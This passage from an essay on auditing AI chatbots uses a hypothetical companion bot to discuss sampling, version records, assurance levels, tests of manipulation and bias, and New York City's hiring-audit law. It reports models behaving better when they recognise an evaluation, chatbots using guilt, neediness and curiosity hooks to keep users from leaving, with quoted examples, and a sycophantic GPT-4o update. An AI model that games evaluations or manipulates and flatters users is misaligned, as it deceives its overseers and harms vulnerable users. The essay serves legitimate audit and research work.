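The upper bound given by the rule of three applies to the overall mix of conversations from which the tests were drawn. Suppose 1% of Tobin's conversations are with teenagers in a crisis, and the auditor draws 3,000 tests that mirror ordinary use. About 30 of them will be with such teenagers. Even if all 3,000 tests are clean, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 10% for those teenagers, compared with about 0.1% for users as a whole. An auditor who wants a tighter bound for them has to test their kind of conversation separately and in large numbers.

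Professional testers tend to write clearly and directly, whereas a real fifteen-year-old may hint at self-harm in slang, switch languages halfway through, or mention it once in the third week of conversation, between complaints about homework. Tobin's reply can also vary with the operator's default settings, the time of day and the information Tobin has stored about the user.

Logs would give the auditor real conversations, but experts disagree about how much these help. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that auditors need to "sample the model when it doesn't think that you're looking". Jacob Steinhardt, who leads the nonprofit lab Transluce, objected that random samples of use do not help anyone anticipate new problems. Both are right, depending on what the auditor wants to know. An auditor needs the logs to measure how often Tobin pleads with users today, but has to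 invent conversations to find out what it would do with a new memory feature.

### Recognition, updates and the version on sale

Transluce found that models answer more cautiously when the user appears to work at an AI lab, and a larger sample cannot solve this problem. If a model is more careful during tests, three million tests will still measure only the careful behaviour, though very precisely. An auditor can reduce the risk by using ordinary consumer accounts, giving simulated users believable histories, and replaying real conversations with the users' permission. These are partial remedies, and Steinhardt told Krywko, "We don't really know how to solve it as a field."

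A company can also give the auditor a different system from the one it sells, by design or by mistake. The auditor's test account might have a stricter filter or an older set of instructions. An auditor who sees only the system's predictions might miss the difference. In the cheating experiment by Goyal and colleagues, the probe could not detect plausible substitutes from predictions alone.

The basic remedy is a version record. Before testing, the operator would record a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights (a short code that changes if anyone alters the file), the full text of the instructions, the filter and memory settings, and the randomness setting. It would then keep a dated list of every change. The auditor can open an ordinary account and run the same tests on the public version. Replies will differ in wording even if the two versions are identical, so the auditor has to compare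 how often each version fails. If the operator provides the model's internal scores, the auditor can use them for a more sensitive comparison.

With an accurate version record, everyone can also see when an update has made the audit out of date. Brundage and colleagues propose matching the frequency of checks to the speed of change. Auditors would periodically assess in depth the things that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture. A new release or a serious incident would trigger a fresh review, and automated monitoring would run continuously on things that can change overnight, such as the system's replies and settings.

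For Tobin, monitoring might mean 300 simulated conversations every night. A night with no failures rules out only failure rates above 1%, which is enough to catch a badly broken update but not a rare fault. If the operator changes nothing and the conversations are different each time, the auditor can combine the results, and ten nights with no failures rule out rates above 0.1%. If the auditor reuses the same 300 conversations, the operator can tune Tobin to pass them.

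### Four levels of assurance

Readers cannot tell from an audit's conclusion alone how much the auditor saw and how much they took on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state this on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which they designed for the developers of the most capable models.

At AAL-1, the auditor depends heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about the properties of a particular system. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues called this level the peak of current practice and recommended it as a starting point for frontier AI in general. At AAL-2, which they set as a near-term goal for the leading developers, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the whole company.

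At AAL-3 and AAL-4, auditors make fewer and fewer assumptions and examine the full range of relevant systems, procedures and risks. At AAL-4, they can rule out deception by the company on anything that matters to the conclusion. Brundage and colleagues consider neither level feasible yet, for technical and organisational reasons, and call for research and early pilots.

Tobin's version record illustrates the difference. An auditor at the bottom of the scale might accept the operator's word that the tested version is the one on sale. With more access, the auditor could check the company's own release records. At AAL-4, the auditor would have to be able to detect a forged record. The level describes how far readers can trust the conclusion, not how safe the system is, so an AAL-2 audit may well find that a chatbot is dangerous.

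### Deep access, hidden evidence: METR at Anthropic

Later in 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI, got unusually deep access to Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, to examine how much AI was speeding up research there. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the assessment lasted eleven weeks, from mid-August to late October, and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed about fifteen employees and took no payment from the company.

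METR called its access to Anthropic "unprecedented" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). It included measurements from several stages of training, the computing power used in each, benchmark scores for internal models, and forecasts of a future model's results. But METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Midway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety.

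METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though rates of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. The main public evidence is a combined benchmark score, which rose 1.9 times as fast as before. Other reasonable analyses of the same scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. From the published numbers alone, a reader could be fairly confident that progress had sped up, but not that its pace had doubled.

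METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by stating that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could accelerate other AI developers. METR kept the right to disclose when a redaction affected its findings, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them as protecting commercially sensitive details.

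In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed similar terms for evaluators working inside AI companies. The company could redact proprietary information but could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Chiodo told Krywko that a company that reserves the right to redact has "already lost the game in terms of safety". That goes too far, because METR published its main conclusions, including some unwelcome to Anthropic. But Amodei's safeguard protects only the auditor's freedom to state a conclusion. Readers still cannot check that conclusion, and METR itself said, as quoted by Brinsa, that they must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

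The access still produced information that black-box testing could not have. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not doubled the pace. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's private version gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speedup and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. That review is closer to an audit than the speed estimate is, because METR was judging the evidence against a stated criterion.

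Deep access can come with less secrecy. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, and METR stated that, except where the report said otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. That exercise concerned the risk of AI agents misbehaving inside the companies, while the later one dealt with how a company improves its models, which its competitors would like to know.

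In October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access", but maintained that it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work. For such material, Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a redacted report and giving the full one to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to a regulator. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as necessary to get any report at all, but wants Congress to subpoena the redacted material.

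## Testing for manipulative impact

Persuasion is any attempt to influence what someone believes or does. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), by Google DeepMind researchers Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, defines manipulation as persuasion that bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason. A chatbot that talks someone out of a loan by explaining the interest rate is persuading them without manipulating them, but inventing a deadline to hurry them into signing would be manipulation. Deception, which deliberately causes a false belief, is a form of manipulation, whereas coercion takes options away.

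An auditor can't assume that a persuasive chatbot is manipulative. Akbulut and colleagues cite a 2025 *Science* study of political persuasion, in which Hackenburg and others found that chatbots changed people's views mainly by filling their replies with facts. Tailoring the message to the person added little. People who change their minds because of accurate facts have used their reason, so an auditor would have to check the facts before calling the result manipulation.

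### What European law prohibits

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans some manipulative systems outright. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, issued in February 2025, divide the ban into four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Someone places the system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
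3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

Any chatbot on sale meets the first condition. The second covers more than the word "purposefully" suggests. In the Commission's view, a system can meet it without any human intending the manipulation, because it can learn manipulative habits from its training data or from the ratings people give its replies. Merely incidental manipulation falls outside the ban if the provider took appropriate precautions. One of the Commission's examples of deception is a system that recognises an evaluation and behaves well only until it ends. An auditor who catches a chatbot doing this has evidence about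 whether it is legal, and also knows that the test result is unreliable.

For the third condition, the authorities normally ask how an average member of the affected group would respond. They do not have to prove that the technique has already changed anyone's behaviour, only that it is likely to. Significant harm can be physical, psychological or financial. The Commission considers its severity, scale, duration and reversibility, how it accumulates, and how vulnerable the affected people are.

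Two of the Commission's examples are companion apps. One makes users emotionally dependent, encourages addiction-like behaviour and may contribute to suicide, so the ban could cover it. The other uses a human-like manner to keep users engaged but is unlikely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependence, so it falls outside the ban, though other EU laws still apply. An auditor who read only the first week's conversations might not be able to tell the two apps apart.

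Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The system must also materially distort behaviour and cause significant harm, but it need not impair the ability to make an informed decision. Loneliness does not count as a social situation, because anyone can be lonely. If Tobin exploited an adult's loneliness, only Article 5(1)(a) would apply, but if the user were fifteen, Article 5(1)(b) could also apply. eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* explains that the guidelines aim to help people interpret the bans and apply them uniformly. However, they give the Commission's reading, and a court could read either ban more narrowly.

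### What Adam's Law restricts

California's approach is to list conduct. Under the text on GovBuddy, an operator that admits children must take "reasonable measures to prevent" fourteen kinds of chatbot behaviour. Besides the rules on romance, breaks and flattery that Tobin's auditor had to apply, the chatbot should not:

- claim to be sentient, conscious or capable of emotion
- claim to understand the child through a special or unique relationship
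- encourage the child to rely on it for emotional support
- suggest that the child needs to return frequently
- ask for gifts or purchases as the price of keeping the relationship going
- encourage the child to hide their use of it.

An AI system that tells a child "I missed you" is claiming to have feelings, so the operator should try to prevent even a single instance. A public prosecutor does not have to show that the child believed the statement or suffered from it. A family that sues, however, must show serious emotional distress if it claims emotional harm, or a loss of more than $1,000 per child if it claims financial harm.

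The text on GovBuddy defines a dark pattern as a design choice that substantially undermines users' ability to decide for themselves. Tobin's pleading might well fit that definition, but the ban on dark patterns applies only to the interface for the required safety features and controls. It would cover a time limit hidden three menus deep, for example. The March 2026 version of the bill was broader and would have banned any interface design, feature or technique likely to interfere with a reasonable child's autonomy or choice, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026). Under the final text, an auditor who catches Tobin pleading should cite the rule on breaks rather than the ban on dark patterns.

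Encouraging emotional reliance, like disproportionate flattery, is a matter of degree. Suppose a girl tells Tobin that her dog has died, and Tobin replies that she can always talk to it. Readers will disagree about whether this is ordinary kindness or encouragement to rely on a machine.

### Scripted goodbyes and real logs

An audit can measure how often a system uses manipulative tactics, whether those tactics change what people believe or do, and whether people end up worse off. Adam's Law mostly requires evidence of the tactics, while Article 5 requires evidence of all three. Under Article 5, the effect and the harm need only be likely.

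Scripted conversations are the cheapest way to measure tactics. DarkBench, a 2025 benchmark of manipulative design patterns, scores single replies for behaviour such as flattery and attempts to keep the user talking. It can't detect a tactic that appears only at a certain point in a conversation, such as when the user tries to leave.

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested how six companion apps reply when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played the user and said goodbye after four exchanges. The researchers collected 200 replies from each app, and two of them classified the replies. PolyBuzz replied manipulatively 59% of the time, Talkie 57%, Replika 31%, Character.ai 26.5% and Chai 13.5%, an average of 37.4% across the five. The sixth app, Flourish, which is designed for well-being, gave no manipulative replies. The most common tactic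 was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Others included guilt, hints of something interesting to come, and role-played physical restraint.

These figures are shares of goodbyes, and many users leave without saying goodbye. De Freitas and colleagues searched real conversation logs for 60 farewell expressions. At least one appeared in 23.2% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot, and in 11.5% of 20,810 with Flourish. If users of a typical companion app say goodbye in 12% of conversations and get a manipulative reply 37% of the time, about 4% of conversations contain one. Users were more likely to say goodbye in longer conversations, and did so in more than half of the longest ones, so the most engaged users probably meet these tactics most often.

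Chatterji and others analyzed 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations and found that only 1.9% of messages concerned relationships or personal reflection. A random sample of a general chatbot's logs will therefore contain few such messages. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) notes that emotional conversations appear to be concentrated among more engaged users. To study dependence, an auditor needs to sample heavy users separately and follow the same accounts over time.

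### Simulated users and AI graders

With simulated users, an auditor can test far more behaviours than a team could script by hand. For *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) ran 48,540 conversations with ten models. They turned each of 809 descriptions of good or bad behaviour into three scenarios, each with a teenage and an adult version. One AI model played the user for up to six turns and was instructed to press the chatbot at set moments. Another read the transcript and decided whether the behaviour had occurred.

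The models showed the desired behaviour in 68.7% of the tests for it, but avoided harmful behaviour in only 53.1% of the tests for that. In the tests of psychological harm, the avoidance rate was 44.6%. The models also encouraged dependence more often in simulated teenagers than in adults, the opposite of what Adam's Law is meant to achieve.

The simulated users were trying to provoke failures, and expert reviewers judged that 71% of the conversations they sampled put significant or extreme pressure on the chatbot. The results therefore don't show that chatbots harm people psychologically in more than half of conversations. Simulated people may also draw out more manipulation than real ones. When Akbulut and colleagues compared the two, the model used manipulative tactics more often in the simulated conversations. The benchmark also tests models, so a product built on one of them may do better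 or worse.

The AI grader adds its own errors. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues had it judge the same 240 conversations three times, and it gave the same verdict each time for 82.5% of them. In a separate review, the majority of human experts agreed with it in 83.3% of cases. The grader, GPT-5.6 Luna, was also one of the ten models under test, so some of the conversations it graded were its own. That may be tolerable in research, but an auditor should use a grader from a different developer.

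Grading errors matter most when failures are rare. Suppose Tobin manipulates users in 1% of 10,000 test conversations, and the grader is right 95% of the time. It will flag 95 of the 100 bad conversations but also 495 of the 9,900 good ones, so about five in six flags will be false. Two people can find the false flags by reading all 590 transcripts, which would take a week or two. They should also read a random sample of the conversations the grader passed, to estimate how many failures it missed. People agree well when the categories are concrete. For the goodbye replies, the two coders' agreement scores ranged from 0.91 to 1 (where 1 is perfect), although the researchers then left out the replies on which the coders disagreed. Readers would probably disagree more about whether flattery is "disproportionate".

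### Trials with people

Only experiments with real people can show whether a tactic works. De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion replied with a randomly assigned message, either a polite farewell or one of five manipulative messages. Participants could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes.

After the polite farewell, people stayed for an average of 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages. All five manipulative replies kept them longer. "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" kept them for 42 seconds. The mildest reply, "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing", was the most effective, keeping them for 98 seconds and drawing 3.6 messages. Enjoyment did not explain the extra time. In a sample of the conversations that continued, three-quarters of the users repeated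 that they wanted to go, and many stayed out of politeness.

In a later experiment, needy and coercive messages did the most to make people think badly of the app and want to quit it. The curiosity hook, which gains a company the most extra time from users, therefore does less damage to the company's reputation. It is also the tactic that an auditor looking for begging and threats is most likely to miss.

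A second set of trials measured tactics and effects together. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, using Google's own Gemini 3 Pro. Participants gave their opinion on a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. They then either discussed it with the model or read one-sided information cards, and gave their opinion again. Finally, they could act on their opinion, for example by donating part of their bonus. In some conversations, the model had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics. In others, it had the same goal but no such instructions, and was told not to deceive.

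In the policy conversations, the model told to manipulate used at least one of eight manipulative tactics in 30.3% of its replies, while the other model did so in 8.8%. The two models did not differ significantly in how many people changed their minds or acted, though both moved opinions more than the cards did. Appeals to guilt and fear were associated with less change. This correlation does not prove that guilt backfires, because the model may have used it when people were already resisting.

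The number of tactics a model uses is therefore a poor predictor of their effect. Results from one setting also did not generalize well to another. The model was most effective on investments and least on supplements, and Indian participants differed from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. None of the experiments involved companionship, and the researchers were testing their employer's model, so they were not independent auditors. Auditors can use the same method, but would need to repeat the experiments with the product they are auditing and the kind of people who use it.

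Tests can link effects on participants to particular messages. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a test environment that inserts manipulative messages at fixed points in a live conversation. After each one, participants make a choice, such as whether to accept the chatbot's suggestion. Neutral choices in between make it harder for them to guess what the researchers are studying.

### Slow effects

None of these experiments lasted long enough to show whether an AI companion makes someone lonelier over a year. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* cites experimental evidence that talking to a companion can temporarily relieve loneliness, and other work suggesting that continued use can leave people more disconnected from others. If both are right, a one-week trial would detect the relief but not the later disconnection.

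Longer trials have given mixed results. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) summarises a four-week experiment by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab in which emotional dependence varied with the type of conversation and with whether people typed or spoke. People who initially trusted the chatbot more, or were more drawn to it, became more dependent. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted with a companion every day or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and the word games were more habit-forming.

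That null result does not rule out a small effect. If the trial split its participants evenly and simply compared their final scores, it had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.4 standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. The effects that matter may be much smaller. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either one day or two weeks, assigned at random. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations in the two-week group relative to the one-day group. A simple comparison of final scores would need about 3,100 people to detect an effect that small reliably. Zhao and colleagues detected it with fewer people partly because they surveyed each person repeatedly.

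Two weeks after the experiment, the gap in loneliness was 0.16. The two-week group also felt more competent and more in control of their lives, though neither difference had been significant when the break ended. Only 442 people answered this last survey, and all of them knew which group they had been in, so their expectations may have influenced their answers.

The study also complicates any legal case, because 84% of participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity. Some of those who stopped using it said they had asked friends or colleagues for help instead. A chatbot could therefore make people slightly lonelier just by being useful, without sending any manipulative messages. If an auditor finds that Tobin's heaviest users are lonely, that does not show that its pleading caused their loneliness.

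Observational studies can run for longer, but they can't establish what caused the changes they find. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship with chatbots predicted less contact with other people and, through that, lower well-being. But people may also turn to chatbots because their lives are going badly, and nearly two-thirds of the original group did not return. The researchers corrected statistically for the dropouts, but the correction depends on assumptions about why they left.

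### What OpenAI's checks missed in April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Within days users were sharing replies that praised bad ideas and endorsed risky decisions, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28. Such excessive agreement and flattery is called sycophancy.

OpenAI had tested the update. In an account published that May, it said that its automated evaluations looked good and that users in a small live comparison seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the release measured sycophancy, and it went ahead. It traced the problem partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check.

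An outside auditor who ran the same tests would have approved the update too. The checks had no criterion for flattery and counted users' approval as a sign of quality when it was part of the problem. In a 2026 study in *Science* that the California Senate Judiciary Committee quotes, Cheng and others warn that people prefer sycophantic AI even though it can undermine their ability to correct themselves, so companies have little incentive to reduce it. An auditor could have run a simple test with a good chance of catching the change, by describing the same poor plan to the old and new versions a few hundred times and comparing how often each one praised it. Adam's Law gives auditors of children's chatbots a reason to run that test, but a list written in 2026 will not include every bad behavior that chatbots develop later. When experienced testers say something feels wrong, the auditor should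 treat it as a finding to investigate, even if every score is good.

### From a test result to a legal finding

A transcript in which Tobin begs a fifteen-year-old to stay proves that the conduct occurred. It does not by itself prove a breach of Adam's Law, because the law requires the operator to take reasonable measures, which will not prevent every failure. The auditor should compare the failure rate with the operator's records of what it tested, when it learned of the pleading and how quickly it acted. Comparing the product with others also helps. Flourish gave no manipulative replies to 200 goodbyes. That result rules out only rates above about 1.5%, but it makes it hard for a competitor with a rate of 59% to argue that the problem is unavoidable.

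The operator will probably argue under Article 5 that nobody designed Tobin to manipulate. De Freitas and colleagues attribute the difference between Flourish and the other apps to design intent, but their test can't establish intent. Several of the apps offer characters written by users, and a model may have learned clingy farewells from romantic fiction. On the Commission's reading, an auditor who finds the effect does not need to prove intent, but must show that the manipulation was more than incidental or that the operator failed to take precautions. The best evidence of this is in internal documents, especially records of any experiment in which the operator compared two farewells and chose the one that kept users in the app longer.

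Significant harm is harder to prove. Researchers can't ethically set out to cause it, so Akbulut and colleagues measured small substitutes such as donated bonuses. The most effective farewell kept people for about 80 extra seconds, too little to call significant harm. But a small average can hide serious harm to a few people, and an 80-second delay may matter more when it happens every night at one in the morning. The law also covers harm that is reasonably likely, and the Commission considers the harm's scale, how it accumulates, and how vulnerable the affected people are. An auditor could therefore argue that Tobin pleads, that pleading keeps people talking, and that long-term use is associated with less human contact and lower well-being. But the evidence for each step comes from different people and different products, and the last step is only a correlation. This argument is enough to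 justify an investigation and demand changes, but I would not expect it to support a ban on its own.

Operators can produce better evidence than outsiders. Software companies often release changes in stages, so Tobin's operator could remove the pleading for a randomly chosen half of adult users a few weeks before the rest. It should remove the pleading for children at once. The auditor could then compare how late the two groups of adults stay online, how much they spend and how they answer a short survey on loneliness. This design tests the deployed product on its actual users and exposes nobody to a tactic they were not already facing. If the group without the pleading does clearly better, the operator can no longer say that it could not have foreseen the harm.

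## Testing for bias

When a system selects people, bias is easier to define than manipulation, because an auditor can compare how often the system selects men and women. But bias in a chatbot's free text can take many forms. For example, when a woman asks for advice on a pay rise, the chatbot may suggest a lower figure than it would give a man, explain her rights less clearly, or assume that she has children.

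A system makes unequal decisions if it gives one group fewer interviews, smaller loans or lower salary recommendations than another without good reason. It provides unequal quality of service if, for example, it answers questions less accurately when users write in a regional dialect. Auditors can test for both by comparing results between groups.

Auditors have no obvious standard for judging stereotyped content. If an image generator draws 1,000 nurses and 900 are women, an auditor could compare that share with the nursing workforce, the general population or an even split, and might reach a different verdict each time. Political slant is even harder to judge, because people who disagree about a policy also disagree about where the middle is. An auditor can ask a chatbot to argue for and against the same tax, then compare how often it refuses and how many caveats it adds. But unequal treatment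 can be justified if one side relies on a false claim and the chatbot corrects it.

### Changing only the name

The usual method is a paired-prompt test, in which the auditor sends a system two requests that are identical except for a name or another sign of group membership. Labour economists developed the idea by sending employers fictitious résumés. Gao, Jiang and Yan applied the paired-prompt test to 14 language models in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026).

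Researchers took about 6,000 real entry-level job postings in the United States and invented four pairs of candidates for each. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name. The researchers showed each model one candidate at a time and told it to act as a hiring manager and answer only "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a phone interview. They set the models' randomness to zero, so one run per candidate was enough. An auditor testing a chatbot at its ordinary settings would have to run each prompt many times.

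Each model judged 24,024 pairs of candidates. Bias shows up in the pairs where the two candidates got different answers. With GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, only the White candidate got a "yes" in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443. The difference of 510 pairs is a gap of 2.12 percentage points in favour of White names. If names made no difference, the 1,396 split pairs should divide about evenly. McNemar's test measures how far they depart from that. The result here is (|953 − 443| − 1)² / 1,396, or about 186, and anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

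None of the 13 models from 2024 or later significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, although two of those results would not be significant after correcting for the number of models tested. Most of the 13 also favoured women, one by 5.80 points. An auditor who tested only for bias against Black or female applicants would have missed these biases.

### How the test's design affects the result

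Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found much less bias. They sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models rated applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, or ranked four candidates. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The two studies used different applications and prompts and shared only one model, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5, so their results do not necessarily conflict.

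A null result is evidence against bias only if the test could have detected it, so Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial gaps to some of the rankings to see whether their analysis would find them. The analysis estimated a large gap of 0.50 standard deviations at 0.48, but could not reliably distinguish gaps of 0.05 or 0.10 from zero. The study is therefore good evidence that these tasks had no large biases, but it could easily have missed small ones.

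The order of the candidates affected the rankings about as much as any group difference. Candidates listed first gained 0.11 of a place, so an auditor has to rotate the order. The researchers also nearly reported a false result. When they reworded the instructions, the ratings of Black candidates seemed to fall by 0.32 points relative to the others, but the groups had been assigned to different applications. On the same applications, the difference was 0.01.

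Models can often identify a bias test that changes only the applicant's name. When Vohra and Ravikiran put the same application under four names, the models ranked all four candidates equal every time. Asked in a separate session what the request was for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. They also gave equal ranks to identical applications that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so a tie doesn't show how a model treats race. The researchers avoided this problem by giving the four candidates applications of different quality and rotating them so that each race had each quality level equally often. With this design, the models identified the request as a fairness test without prompting only 2% of the time.

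A name is also only one way to signal a person's demographic group. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a study of 14.8 million prompts in which Tonneau and others signalled the same group in different ways. The models' responses overlapped only partly, and the size and direction of the apparent bias depended on the signal. The paper also cites evidence that models make racist decisions based on dialect alone. An auditor should therefore vary names, dialect and explicit statements separately, and report a result for each.

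The method also works on free text if the auditor decides in advance what to count. For Tobin, the auditor could write pairs of conversations in which a teenager hints at self-harm, with only the name or dialect changed. Graders who cannot see which version they are reading would record whether Tobin offers a crisis line and whether its advice is accurate. If Tobin offered the line to 94% of one group and 90% of the other, the auditor would need about 720 conversations per group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. The auditor has a reason to test for this because Adam's Law includes unlawful discrimination among its covered harms.

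### The impact ratio

The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. If a tool advances 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75. Under a long-standing US guideline, the four-fifths rule, federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal law on workplace discrimination, has called this guideline "merely a rule of thumb".

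The ratio means little without the group sizes. With 100 applicants in each group, the standard error of the 10-point gap between rates of 30% and 40% is √(0.3 × 0.7/100 + 0.4 × 0.6/100), or about 6.7 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the gap, from about −3 to 23 points, so there may be no real gap. With 1,000 applicants in each group, the interval is about 6 to 14 points.

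By then the auditor can be confident that the gap is real, but not that it breaks the guideline, because the 95% interval for the ratio still runs from about 0.66 to 0.85. If the observed rates stayed at 30% and 40%, the auditor would need about 3,500 applicants in each group to put the whole interval below 0.8.

The ratio can also make a serious difference look small. Tobin's crisis-line rates of 90% and 94% give a ratio of 0.96, well above four-fifths, yet Tobin fails 10% of one group and 6% of the other. Applying a hiring guideline to a safety feature would hide the difference that the auditor should report. When few people are selected, the ratio makes a small percentage-point gap look large. In a 2004 field experiment that Gao and colleagues describe, White names received 50% more callbacks from employers than Black names. The gap was only about 3.2 percentage points, but the ratio was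 0.67.

### What happened in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, was the first law to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. It covers automated tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions in hiring and promotion. This may include a language model that scores résumés, but it excludes a chatbot that only answers applicants' questions. Employers may use a covered tool only if it has had an independent audit within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates.

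*The Rules of the City of New York* require the auditor of a tool that selects people to calculate the selection rate and impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group scoring above the median. The summary must also state how many people the auditor left out because their sex or race was unknown.

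The rules do not require a confidence interval, and one of their worked examples shows why they should. Its 168 applicants include four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander women, two of whom scored above the median, giving a ratio of 0.67. If a third had scored above the median, the ratio would have been 1.00. The auditor may leave out a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but these four women make up 2.4%, so the exception does not cover them.

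Local Law 144 does not set a pass mark, so it allows an employer to publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool. But the published figure could help an applicant sue under other discrimination laws, so an employer with a bad result has a good reason not to publish it.

Few employers published audit reports or notices to candidates. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched for the documents of 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to half an hour on each, and found 18 reports and 13 notices. The study could not establish how many of the other employers had broken the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether their tools are covered. Of the 26 that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The researchers call it "null compliance" when outsiders cannot tell whether a company is ignoring the law or has no duty under it.

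Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8. These reports may not be representative of the tools in use, since several auditors told researchers in a companion study that clients had paid for audits and then declined to post them.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, later collected 116 audits and found that 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. Each audit contains many ratios, so the change is smaller than it seems. The researchers were more worried that 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose 30 of 100 women and 40% of men advanced, and another 50 applicants did not give their sex. If all 50 were women, the women's selection rate could be as low as 30/150 if none of them advanced or as high as 80/150 if all of them did, and the ratio could be anywhere from 0.50 to 1.33. Gerchick and colleagues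 made this calculation for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. Applicants with missing data will rarely all belong to one group, but even when the researchers assumed that these applicants resembled the rest, the figure was 28%.

Some audits did not use data from real applicants. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* (2023) allows auditors to use test data when there is too little real data. Gerchick and colleagues found audits in which the applicants' scores came from a random number generator, so the scores gave no information about the tool.

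The department, which enforces the law, caught little of this. The State Comptroller published a review of its work in December 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department relied on complaints to find violations, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department.

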